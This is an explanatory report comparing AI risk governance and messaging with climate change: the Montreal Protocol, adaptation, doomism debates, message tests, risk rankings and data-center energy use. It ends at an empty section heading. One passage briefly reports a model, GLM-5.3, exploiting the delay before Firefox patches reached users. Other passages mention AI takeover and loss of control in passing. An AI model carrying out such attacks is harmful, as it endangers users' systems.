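The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be a better environmental model for AI than the climate treaties. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Billions of people used products containing CFCs, but only a few companies made the chemicals, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments limited what producers could make and what countries could trade, so they didn't have to persuade consumers to feel guilty about using CFCs.

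The small number of CFC producers was only part of why the Montreal Protocol worked. DuPont, which had resisted regulation for years, came out in favor of international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country joined, cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In Olson's terms, the American share of the benefit was about 65 times the cost. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

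Like CFCs, AI has few producers and a supply chain that governments could use to pressure holdouts. But it has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, since a safer model that does less can't replace a more powerful one. And no government has an agreed estimate of what it would save by restraining AI.

Cheating was also less dangerous under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Production fell again, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only briefly. If AI is a weakest-link problem, discovering a cheater several years late could be fatal. Cheating would also be harder to detect than it was with CFCs, which show up in air samples, because a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are training.

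The number of governments involved also affects how hard it is to reach an agreement. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The paper also describes a trade-off between including more countries and setting stricter rules, and cites the Paris Agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval.

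Strict rules among a few countries therefore look more promising for frontier AI than weak rules among nearly two hundred. But Cihon and colleagues warn that talks on new technologies tend to be hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the relevant computing power, but they are also the two governments that most fear falling behind each other.

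### Adapting as developers multiply

Restraining a few developers becomes less effective as the number of developers grows. In 2024, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that society should also prepare for AI systems that nobody managed to keep out of circulation. They call this *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm that a given level of AI capability would do. They add that controlling which systems exist "impedes beneficial use-cases as well as harmful ones" (quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*).

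"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage afterward. For a cyberattack on a power grid, a government might deter attackers by punishing them, require utilities to fix weaknesses quickly, and keep spare equipment so that power comes back within hours.

In the Firefox attacks, GLM-5.3 exploited the delay between the publication of a fix and its arrival on people's computers. Browser makers could defend users by shortening that delay, whether or not anyone restricts the model. The lag between closed and open-weight models also helps defenders. If the best closed model can find a weakness about six months before a downloadable one can, defenders with access to the closed model have about six months to repair it.

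Some threats are much harder to defend against. Software updates can reach a billion devices in days, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine against an engineered virus takes far longer. Adaptation can't help with a takeover that has already succeeded. It works best against misuse and disruption, where the number of actors is growing fastest, and worst against loss of control, where a few developers still make the decisions.

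Adaptation would also be unequal. The UN AI panel warns that developing countries are especially vulnerable to AI misuse because they have less capacity to resist it and recover, although they build almost none of the models. Many of them have likewise contributed little to climate change but can't afford sea walls. If frontier developers and their governments create most of the danger, there's a good case for making them pay for some of the defenses, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for new refrigerator factories in countries that had used few CFCs.

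## What do arguments over climate doomism show about AI doom messages?

People who think catastrophe is inevitable have little reason to support limits on AI developers or defenses against their models. Since 2017, climate scientists and journalists have argued over whether frightening messages lead people to believe this. *Doomism* strictly means the view that it is too late to prevent catastrophe, but critics also use the word for very alarming warnings that don't claim this. Some research supports frightening warnings, especially when they include something people can do, but it gives little reason to tell people that all is lost.

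### The fight over "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017, New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described what unchecked emissions might cause within a century, including famine, economic collapse, lethal heat and plagues released from melting ice. Sierra Club's *Fear Factor* defended the article as a thought experiment and reported that it was already the most-read in the magazine's history.

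In Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017), most of the climate scientists who reviewed the article found many of its facts sound but the overall impression exaggerated. For example, Wallace-Wells had written that new satellite data showed the globe warming more than twice as fast since 1998 as scientists had thought, when in fact researchers had corrected one dataset that used to show less warming than the others. One reviewer, Pierre Friedlingstein, complained that errors like this make it easy to dismiss climate change altogether. David Archer of the University of Chicago also found errors but thought the article's general thrust was fair.

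The best-known critic was the climatologist Michael Mann, who objected in *Fear Won't Save Us* (2017) to presenting climate change as unsolvable. Days later, *Doomsday scenarios are as harmful as climate change denial* (Mann, Hassol and Toles, 2017) argued that doomism and denial lead to the same inaction, because there is no reason to cut emissions if warming is a hoax or beyond anyone's control.

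Mann later added that doomism helps people who want to delay climate action. In Scientific American's *Climate Deniers Shift Tactics to ‘Inactivism’*, he said that conservative media were promoting Guy McPherson, an ecologist who predicted the end of life on Earth within about ten years. Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024) reports that Mann accused "bad actors" of encouraging doomism to sideline the people most likely to campaign. But he had admitted in 2021 that he had no evidence of fossil fuel companies funding McPherson. The claim of a deliberate strategy is therefore weaker than the claim that hopelessness benefits polluters, which could be true without any conspiracy.

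Mann's critics replied that understatement had done more damage. Common Dreams (2017) attributed the understatement to a fear of paralyzing people and to what climate scientist James Hansen called scientific reticence. Wallace-Wells (2019), in *Time to Panic*, pointed out that most Americans wouldn't pay even $10 a month to address warming and voters in Washington State had just rejected a modest carbon tax. He asked whether these people thought the fight was lost or not yet necessary. The second seems much more likely, which makes complacency a bigger obstacle than despair.

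*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, gives this reply some support. It found that scientists had underestimated at least some important effects of warming, and argued that they tend to err toward caution rather than alarm. But a reviewer in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* notes that predictions of the overall pace of warming have been broadly accurate since at least 1990. Both can be true, because a forecast can be right about the average temperature and still underestimate the resulting loss of ice.

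### Three messages that people call doom

Mann and Wallace-Wells disagreed less than their headlines suggest. Mann and colleagues wanted the public to hear about worst cases, and Wallace-Wells believed in 2019 that people could still avoid three degrees of warming. Neither was telling people to give up. Much of the confusion comes from using "doom" for three different messages:

- **"This could be catastrophic."** The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction belongs here, since it gives no probability.
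- **"This will probably kill us."** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes this claim about superhuman AI, on the condition that somebody builds it. The book also has a remedy, which is not to build it.
- **"Nothing can be done."** McPherson's prediction is the climate version. Yudkowsky came close in an essay of April 1, 2022, which proposed that humanity aim to "die with dignity", though even that essay urged people to keep improving the odds.

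A calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is *p* if nobody acts, and that action would cut that chance by a fraction *e*. Action then lowers the chance by *p* × *e*. The numbers below are invented.

| What the listener concludes | *p* | *e* | Risk that action removes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could be catastrophic, and action would help a lot | 10% | 50% | 5 |
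| It will probably kill us, but action would help a lot | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| It will probably kill us, and action would barely help | 80% | 5% | 4 |
| Nothing can be done | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Suppose a message raises a listener's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 80%. If they still think action would remove half the risk, they have eight times as much reason to act. If the message also convinces them that action would remove less than a sixteenth of it, they have less reason to act than before. An advocate who says "we're all going to die" addresses only the probability and leaves the audience to guess how much action would help.

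### Does fear make people act?

Mann and colleagues wrote that "fear does not motivate", and some climate research supports this. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies, one of images of climate change and one of icons that represent it. Frightening images and icons attracted attention but generally didn't make people feel personally engaged. Unthreatening ones that connected with everyday concerns were more engaging.

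Research on frightening messages in general suggests the opposite. Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined results from 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants, that compared frightening messages with less frightening ones or none. The frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Albarracín says in Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say* that there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfire.

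The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts this review with a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies, in which threat had a limited effect, and only on people who felt able to act. Both reviews found that fear works better when people have a way to act, though they differ on whether it works without one.

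This is a problem for AI advocates because much of the research on fear concerns health, where the remedy is usually something one person can do, such as getting a vaccine. The actions available against an AI takeover are political, like calling a senator, and their effect on the danger is hard to see. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for actions people take once than for actions they have to repeat, and political campaigns need people to act repeatedly.

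Wallace-Wells cites past campaigns as evidence that fear can also drive politics. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* helped bring about the American ban on the pesticide DDT, even though critics called the book alarmist, and opponents of nuclear weapons and drunk driving also relied on fear. But each of these campaigns had a clear demand. Greta Thunberg, too, went on to ask people to act after saying "I want you to panic", a line that Grist's *It's time for climate change communicators to listen to social science* credits with helping to start a protest movement. Wallace-Wells and Grist also chose these cases because they succeeded, and a list of frightening campaigns that failed would probably be longer.

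The 63-country experiment on climate messages suggests that the effect of gloomy messages depends on what researchers measure. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) gave one group gloomy facts about climate impacts, in the style of real news stories. This increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest gain on that measure from any of the 11 approaches. Other approaches did best at changing beliefs and policy support.

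The researchers also measured effort. As *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* explains, participants could choose to do a tedious task, searching through numbers for particular combinations, to get trees planted. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Gloom therefore seems good at spreading a message and unproven at getting people to work for a cause, much as O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found. (Sharing a post takes seconds, so it's a poor guide to who will come to a protest.)

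Hopeful messages haven't worked any better. *Hopium or empowering hope* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement. Messages meant to give people hope increased engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. Telling people that society could solve the problem had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Telling them that they personally could help had an effect of 0.18, though only two studies tested this. People who felt hopeful because they thought climate change wasn't a problem were less engaged.

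So advocates can't simply replace fear with optimism. In both sets of studies, the most promising part of a message is a believable action for the listener to take, which is also the part that AI safety advocates find hardest to supply.

### What deadlines cost

A deadline can make an otherwise accurate warning misleading. In October 2018, the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Journalists turned this into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. In January 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, described young people as fearing that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally. The 2030 date was a milestone toward one temperature target, but within months people were taking it as the date the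 world would end.

Later that year, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues urged the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly. Other deadlines were shorter. Wallace-Wells reported that Guterres gave the world until 2020 to change course. By Mann's account, McPherson gave humanity ten years in 2017 and ten years again in 2021.

After warming passed 1.5°C in 2024, climate advocates pointed out that the target refers to an average over many years. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes them hastily switching to the message that every fraction of a degree matters. But the public doesn't seem to have given up. In 2026, Gallup still found American concern about climate change near its high point. The missed target may have hurt advocates' credibility with doubters more than it reduced support among people who already agreed with them.

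Wallace-Wells also gave a better way of describing urgency. If the world had started cutting emissions in 2000, cuts of about 2% a year would have kept warming safely under two degrees. Starting in 2019 would have required about 5% a year, and waiting another decade would require about 9%. Readers can see from these numbers that delay makes the task harder, but they aren't given a date after which starting is pointless.

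Dated AI scenarios carry the same danger. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, although Kokotajlo's median forecast was already somewhat later than 2027. By the end of 2025 he said 2030 was more likely. The group then shortened its forecasts twice in 2026, and by November they were back to 2027. Someone who had treated the title as a deadline would have relaxed in late 2025 and panicked a year later.

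Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, and the AI Futures Project publishes its revisions. But campaigners create a problem when they repeat the year without the uncertainty. If people are still in charge in 2028, skeptics will quote the title *AI 2027*, whatever probabilities the forecasters gave. Campaigners could avoid this by tying their demands to what AI systems can do instead of to a year. For example, they could ask for independent testing before any company lets AI run most of its research.

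### Extinction came last in a message test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested AI messages directly in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. The survey used 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scored about zero.

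Jobs scored highest, children came second, and existential risk came last. Scores for the messages about children varied the least, so that theme seems to work however it is worded. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The paper's abstract says that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

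Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge they haven't tested these explanations for AI. The first looks doubtful, because in 2022 about twenty laboratories failed to replicate a classic experiment on reminders of death. The third fits the results better, since nearly everyone knows a child or has a job and can relate to dangers that affect them.

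The method can't show that extinction messages fail, though. When people have to rank messages against each other, one theme must come last, even if every message would have moved them. The study also had no control group that saw no message, and it didn't measure whether participants later signed a petition or called a politician. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks in everyday life, so they had a stake in the result.

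Although job loss was the winning theme, people in focus groups rarely saw it as a political matter. They cared deeply about losing their jobs, but many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They concede that the only result might be age limits for chatbots. For anyone mainly worried about loss of control, that is a serious gap in the strategy, because an age limit protects children but does nothing about a system that escapes its developer. Safety tests could help with both problems, so advocates who lead with children need to choose the policy as carefully as the message.

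Their survey of five countries also identified an audience for whom the climate comparison might work. They estimate that about 31 million people belong to a group they call "World Guardians", who vote, sign petitions, worry about climate change more than average and expect AI to make it worse. The group leans socially progressive, so a message that suits them could put off Republicans.

### The case for stating the full danger

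Some AI safety advocates think softening the message is dishonest and ineffective. If someone believes AI will probably kill everyone, talking only about jobs hides their main reason for speaking. Listeners who find out later may feel manipulated. And a person who mentions extinction in an embarrassed aside full of caveats doesn't sound like they believe it.

These advocates point to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller with a title that plainly warns of human extinction. Some of them complain that other people in AI safety then wasted the attention by explaining at length why the danger was more complicated. They would rather get the public's attention with a simple, shocking claim and add the details later.

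The first half of that plan has some support. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that gloomy messages spread. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer argued in WNYC's *We're Maybe, Probably, Mostly Doomed* (2017) that discussing extreme cases helps educate the public. Most people in the small Harvard survey who knew only a little about AI risk raised their estimates of it after hearing the book's argument. They heard a full talk, however, while participants in the 2025 message test saw a sentence or two.

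Giving the details later is risky if some of them are wrong. After "The Uninhabitable Earth" was published, critics spent weeks on satellite data and methane instead of on how bad four degrees of warming would be. Honest advocates also don't all have to say the same thing. Yudkowsky can honestly say that he expects everyone to die, but someone who puts the chance at 5% can't, and would do better to say that a 5% chance of extinction is intolerable.

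Events in 2026 count against the strongest claim on the other side, that the public can't engage with extinction at all. By September, fear of AI destroying humanity was prominent enough for Trump to call it a hoax. Extinction warnings evidently hadn't made people stop listening. That month YouGov found that concern about AI was rising quickly, and most Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

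It's much harder to say that the warnings caused the concern, because the Hugging Face break-in had given people a real example that summer and they were still worried about jobs and children. The break-in may also have changed which messages work. If messages about extinction did badly in October 2025 because extinction seemed remote from anything people had seen, they might do better now, and repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether they do.

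The climate comparison could still undermine a blunt warning. Some advocates find that people are tired of hearing that the world is about to end, after decades of climate warnings. No experiment seems to have measured how much this fatigue affects reactions to AI. But an advocate who says that AI could kill everyone and then compares it to climate change encourages listeners to treat the warning like others they have learned to live with.

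## What happens when AI risk is ranked against climate change?

Some advocates say that AI is a bigger danger than climate change. Ranking AI higher keeps it from sounding like one more problem people have learned to live with, but it starts an argument with people who think climate should come first.

The best-known ranking came from Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, shortly after he left Google. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) reported his view that AI could pose a "more urgent" threat to humanity than climate change. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes him as saying he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he also called a huge risk. His reason for the ranking was that people know how to deal with climate change ("just stop burning carbon"), but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should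 do".

Daniel's headline turned "more urgent" into "a bigger threat", which is a different claim. A danger can be more urgent because there is less time to prepare for it, even if it would do less harm.

### Why the extinction statement left out climate

Later that month, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists climate scientists among the signatories but doesn't explain why the sentence leaves out climate change. McKibben, who signed the statement, told reporters that people had ignored the early warnings about warming 35 years before, so it would be smart to "think this one through", according to The Columbian.

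Readers of an online forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, debated the omission of climate change in *Statement on AI extinction*. One was surprised by it, because climate change is the major risk that the world is handling comparatively well, and didn't find it very reassuring if AI gets only as much attention as future pandemics. Another approved, because AI risk seemed more like nuclear and biological risks, with fewer actors and more abrupt harm. A third, who also approved, expected a climate comparison to draw attacks from the American right and also from the left, which would take it as a sign of not caring enough about climate.

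These are commenters' guesses about tactics. A simpler possible reason is that the sentence is about extinction, which few climate scientists expect warming to cause.

People still compared AI risk to climate change even though climate was left out. A critic quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction* objected to putting existential AI risk "on the same level as climate change and pandemics".

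### People who said other problems mattered more

Members of the public brought up climate change too. The research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans, recruited online, whether they agreed with the statement and why. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published the results that August. Of the 342 people who disagreed, 36% wrote that other priorities were more important, and climate change came up particularly often. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. (Some people gave more than one reason.)

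The 36% is about 123 people, or 11% of all participants. Many of them objected to the statement's comparison with nuclear war. Nobody had asked them about climate, but one wrote, "I think climate change is a closer problem", and another wanted resources moved from AI to climate change and social movements.

Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half gave other priorities as a reason, compared with 28% of the older half. Rethink Priorities found this difference while comparing demographic groups on eight types of answer, and such searches produce some differences by chance. The result (p = 0.0027) would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 18 comparisons, but eight types of answer and three demographic traits make at least 24.

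The study also can't show that the comparison with nuclear war reduced support for the statement, because someone can find the comparison absurd and still want strict rules for AI. The answers are more than three years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study. Many respondents assumed that dangerous AI was far off, which is harder to believe after the Hugging Face break-in, and adults under 30 have since become more concerned about AI.

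### Extinction, probability and time

People who rank AI first often argue that climate change will do terrible damage but won't end humanity. In *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), a columnist accepts the World Health Organization's estimate that climate change will kill an extra 250,000 people a year. The columnist compares this with a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and concludes that AI is the greater threat.

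Over 75 years, 250,000 deaths a year add up to about 19 million. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a chance *p* of human extinction means *p* × 8.2 billion expected deaths.

| Estimate of AI extinction risk | Chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Under 0.8 million |
| Level at which AI equals 75 years of climate deaths | 0.23% | 19 million |
| Median researcher, 2023 survey | 5% | 410 million |
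| Hinton's lower figure | 10% | 820 million |

The WHO figure covers only a few causes of death, such as heat and malaria. But even if the true toll were ten times higher, anyone who put the AI risk above 2.3% would still rank AI first. Someone who agrees with LeCun would rank climate change first by a wide margin. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

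The columnist overstates the case by suggesting that AI experts' most optimistic figure is probably scarier than climatologists' worst. The 5% figure is the middle of the range, and LeCun's estimate is more than 500 times smaller. The columnist also describes the AI danger as coming "very soon", but the quoted average of 14.4% comes from a question about the next 100 years.

Counting deaths leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Philosophers who include future generations therefore tend to give extinction much more weight than even a very large disaster that humanity survives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change.

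Jack Hopkins, who writes a political newsletter, said that AI was a bigger priority than climate change, then decided that this was too broad. He clarified it in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* (Hopkins, 2026), where his narrower claim is about timing. He argues that AI is developing faster than laws and institutions can respond, and that decisions in the next few years will affect how people handle everything else, including climate. Like Hinton, he had to reassure people that he still cared about climate change.

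Chatonsky doesn't rank one above the other. He calls climate change the stronger known risk and AI a more uncertain one that might turn out to be worse, because a permanent loss of control would be harder to reverse than severe warming. He is bothered that governments have spent decades building institutions for climate and have almost nothing comparable for AI. This neglect is a good argument for spending the next dollar on AI, but it doesn't show that AI is the bigger danger, since money can do more good on a small, neglected problem than on a large one that is already well funded.

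Environmentalists rank the risks differently. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, while Porritt, in *CALLING THE ODDS ON DOOMSDAY*, puts AI "right up there" with the climate crisis and nuclear war. McKibben also thinks the dangers of AI are good reasons to "pull the plug" on it as far as people still can, but Hinton, who ranked AI as possibly more urgent than climate change, in 2023 dismissed a pause as "utterly unrealistic".

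How someone ranks AI against climate change is thus a poor guide to what they want done about AI. An advocate who insists that AI is worse could lose McKibben's agreement on the ranking without gaining anything, since he already supports stronger limits on AI than many people who rank it first.

### How surveys rank the two

Experts outside the AI field generally put climate change first. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked over 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organizations how severe more than 30 risks would be, both in the next two years and in the next ten.

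| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4th | 1st |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |

AI rose more places than any other risk when experts considered a longer period. Extreme weather still ranked higher, but its lead over AI shrank from 26 places to 4. The experts answered in 2025, so their rankings don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in.

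The rankings also depend on how the forum divides up risks. AI makes both misinformation and cyberattacks easier, but each has its own entry, and both rank far above "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" over two years. A single entry for all the harm that AI contributes to might well have ranked above extreme weather over that period. Climate change is split up too, with "critical change to Earth systems" listed separately from extreme weather and ranked third over ten years.

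The public also put climate ahead in older polls. In 2023, YouGov let Americans choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change, and about 17% AI or robots. Rethink Priorities concluded from polling at the time that AI risk was not a niche concern, but that it worried people much less than climate change or nuclear weapons.

More recent surveys suggest that AI still ranks low against other public issues, as it did in 2025 research by the Seismic Foundation that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. The big polls from the fall of 2026 mostly asked about AI by itself, so it is unclear whether that year's events have changed its ranking.

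A survey comparing Covid-19 with climate change shows how easily such rankings can change. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) asked 1,858 people in June 2020, when Britain was still under fairly strict lockdown, which was the bigger threat to the future of three places.

| Place | Covid-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
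| The UK | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

The same people, in the same survey, ranked the two level for their own country but put climate change 22 points ahead for the world. A poll on AI and climate change could probably produce either order too, depending on whether it asked about a person's job next year, the country's weather or the survival of humanity. Anyone who quotes such a ranking should therefore include the question.

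### Does worrying about AI use up worry about climate?

Some climate advocates fear that attention to AI will make people care less about warming. According to the psychologist Elke Weber's *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so concern about one danger falls when another becomes more prominent. Early support came from the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell as people worried about money.

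The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change didn't change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and human-caused.

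That is good evidence against a large effect, because a sample of this size would have picked up quite a small drop. But it isn't conclusive, because school strikes and Australian wildfires were also in the news between the two surveys and could have offset a decline. The question "how serious is it?" also measures judgment, while the hypothesis is about emotion, and people can still think climate change is serious while worrying about something else. Other studies found less worry about climate during the pandemic and during wars, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed.

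Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry since 2008. If so, AI is unlikely to push it out. In March 2026, six months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, 44% of Americans told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about climate change (Cymposium, *the wrong apocalypse*, 2026).

### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

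The best experiments on competing worries about AI compare one AI danger with another. Critics have long said that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about extinction, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none.

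The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. The strongest sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

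This finding does not rule out that AI warnings reduce concern about climate. A story about AI causing extinction presents AI as dangerous, so it could easily make people more worried about AI's other harms, but it gives them no similar reason to worry about climate change. Participants also rated each danger separately and could give all of them high scores, whereas a real choice between AI and climate would force them to put one first.

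Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the results. Their data are public, so if climate was one of those issues, another researcher could check whether the extinction headlines made it seem less important. That would still only show the immediate effect of reading five headlines, not the effect of reading about AI for a year.

### News space, money and legislative time

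*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these experiments leave open whether extinction stories affect funding, public agendas and regulators' attention. These are all more limited than worry. A person can worry more about AI without worrying less about climate change, but a newspaper can't give the same front-page space to both an AI story and a flood.

In the pandemic study, people's views of climate change barely moved, but the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. AI may be drawing attention away from climate change in a similar way. The Star wrote in October 2026 that AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation", and McKibben gave an entire issue of his climate newsletter to AI that month, promising readers he wouldn't do it often.

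Commentators disagree about which subject is crowding out the other. The Spectator columnist complained that an AI-guided drone killing three Ukrainian civilians got a few paragraphs while British media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans, by an admittedly unscientific count. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* claims that interest in climate alarm faded first and AI doom filled the gap. Gallup's figures suggest that the public, at least, hadn't lost interest in climate change.

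Losing money to AI safety is a bigger concern for climate charities than for government climate programs, because charitable donors have much less to give. Chatonsky puts spending on cutting emissions in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If governments moved $1 billion a year from a $200 billion climate budget to AI safety, the climate budget would shrink by 0.5%. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that charitable donors gave between $9 billion and $16 billion worldwide to limit climate change in 2023, so moving $1 billion would take roughly 6–11% of it.

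Legislative time may be the scarcest resource of all. The US House passed a major climate bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The Senate spent much of the following year on health care, though that was only one of several reasons the climate bill failed.

AI safety campaigners have needed little parliamentary time so far. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time advisers briefing the British parliament, has persuaded 125 politicians from different parties to sign a statement recognizing the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Spectator column. Signing takes a few minutes, but the binding regulation that the statement calls for would need committee hearings, drafting and votes, which could delay an energy bill.

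## Has AI's energy and water use become the main public link to climate?

Most people probably connect AI to climate change through data centers, warehouses of computers that need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in July 2026. The analogy between AI risk and climate change, by contrast, circulates mostly among advocates, executives and commentators.

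The case that energy and water use has become the main public link between AI and climate rests on polls and the size of the movement against data centers. A count of news stories would be a better test, but no published count seems to compare coverage of AI's energy and water use with coverage of catastrophic risk.

### Electricity and carbon

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centers accounted for a much larger share of that year's growth in electricity use, roughly 70 of 830 TWh, or 8%.

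These figures cover all computing, including email, streaming and business software. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, which lets us calculate an upper limit on their share. If they used *A* TWh in 2025, they used *A*/1.5 the year before, an increase of *A*/3. All data centers together added 70 TWh, so unless use at other data centers fell, *A* was at most about 210 TWh. That is less than half of data centers' electricity use and under 1% of the world's.

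The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world total, with AI-focused centers tripling their use. The share in the United States is already higher, at roughly 4.4% of national electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018 (Fortune, 2026). *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection of 11.8% by 2030.

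Data centers' carbon emissions are small relative to the attention they get. The IEA expects them to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now, or 0.4% of the world total. Using the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne, a year of emissions at the 2035 level would warm the planet by about 0.00016°C.

Climate campaigners can fairly reply that almost any industry looks small by this measure, and that most plans for stopping warming require emissions to fall. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient computing and purchases of renewable power. Some American data center developers are also building their own gas plants rather than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA thinks 15–27 gigawatts of on-site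 gas may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, and gas plants can run for decades.

### Water on site and at the power plant

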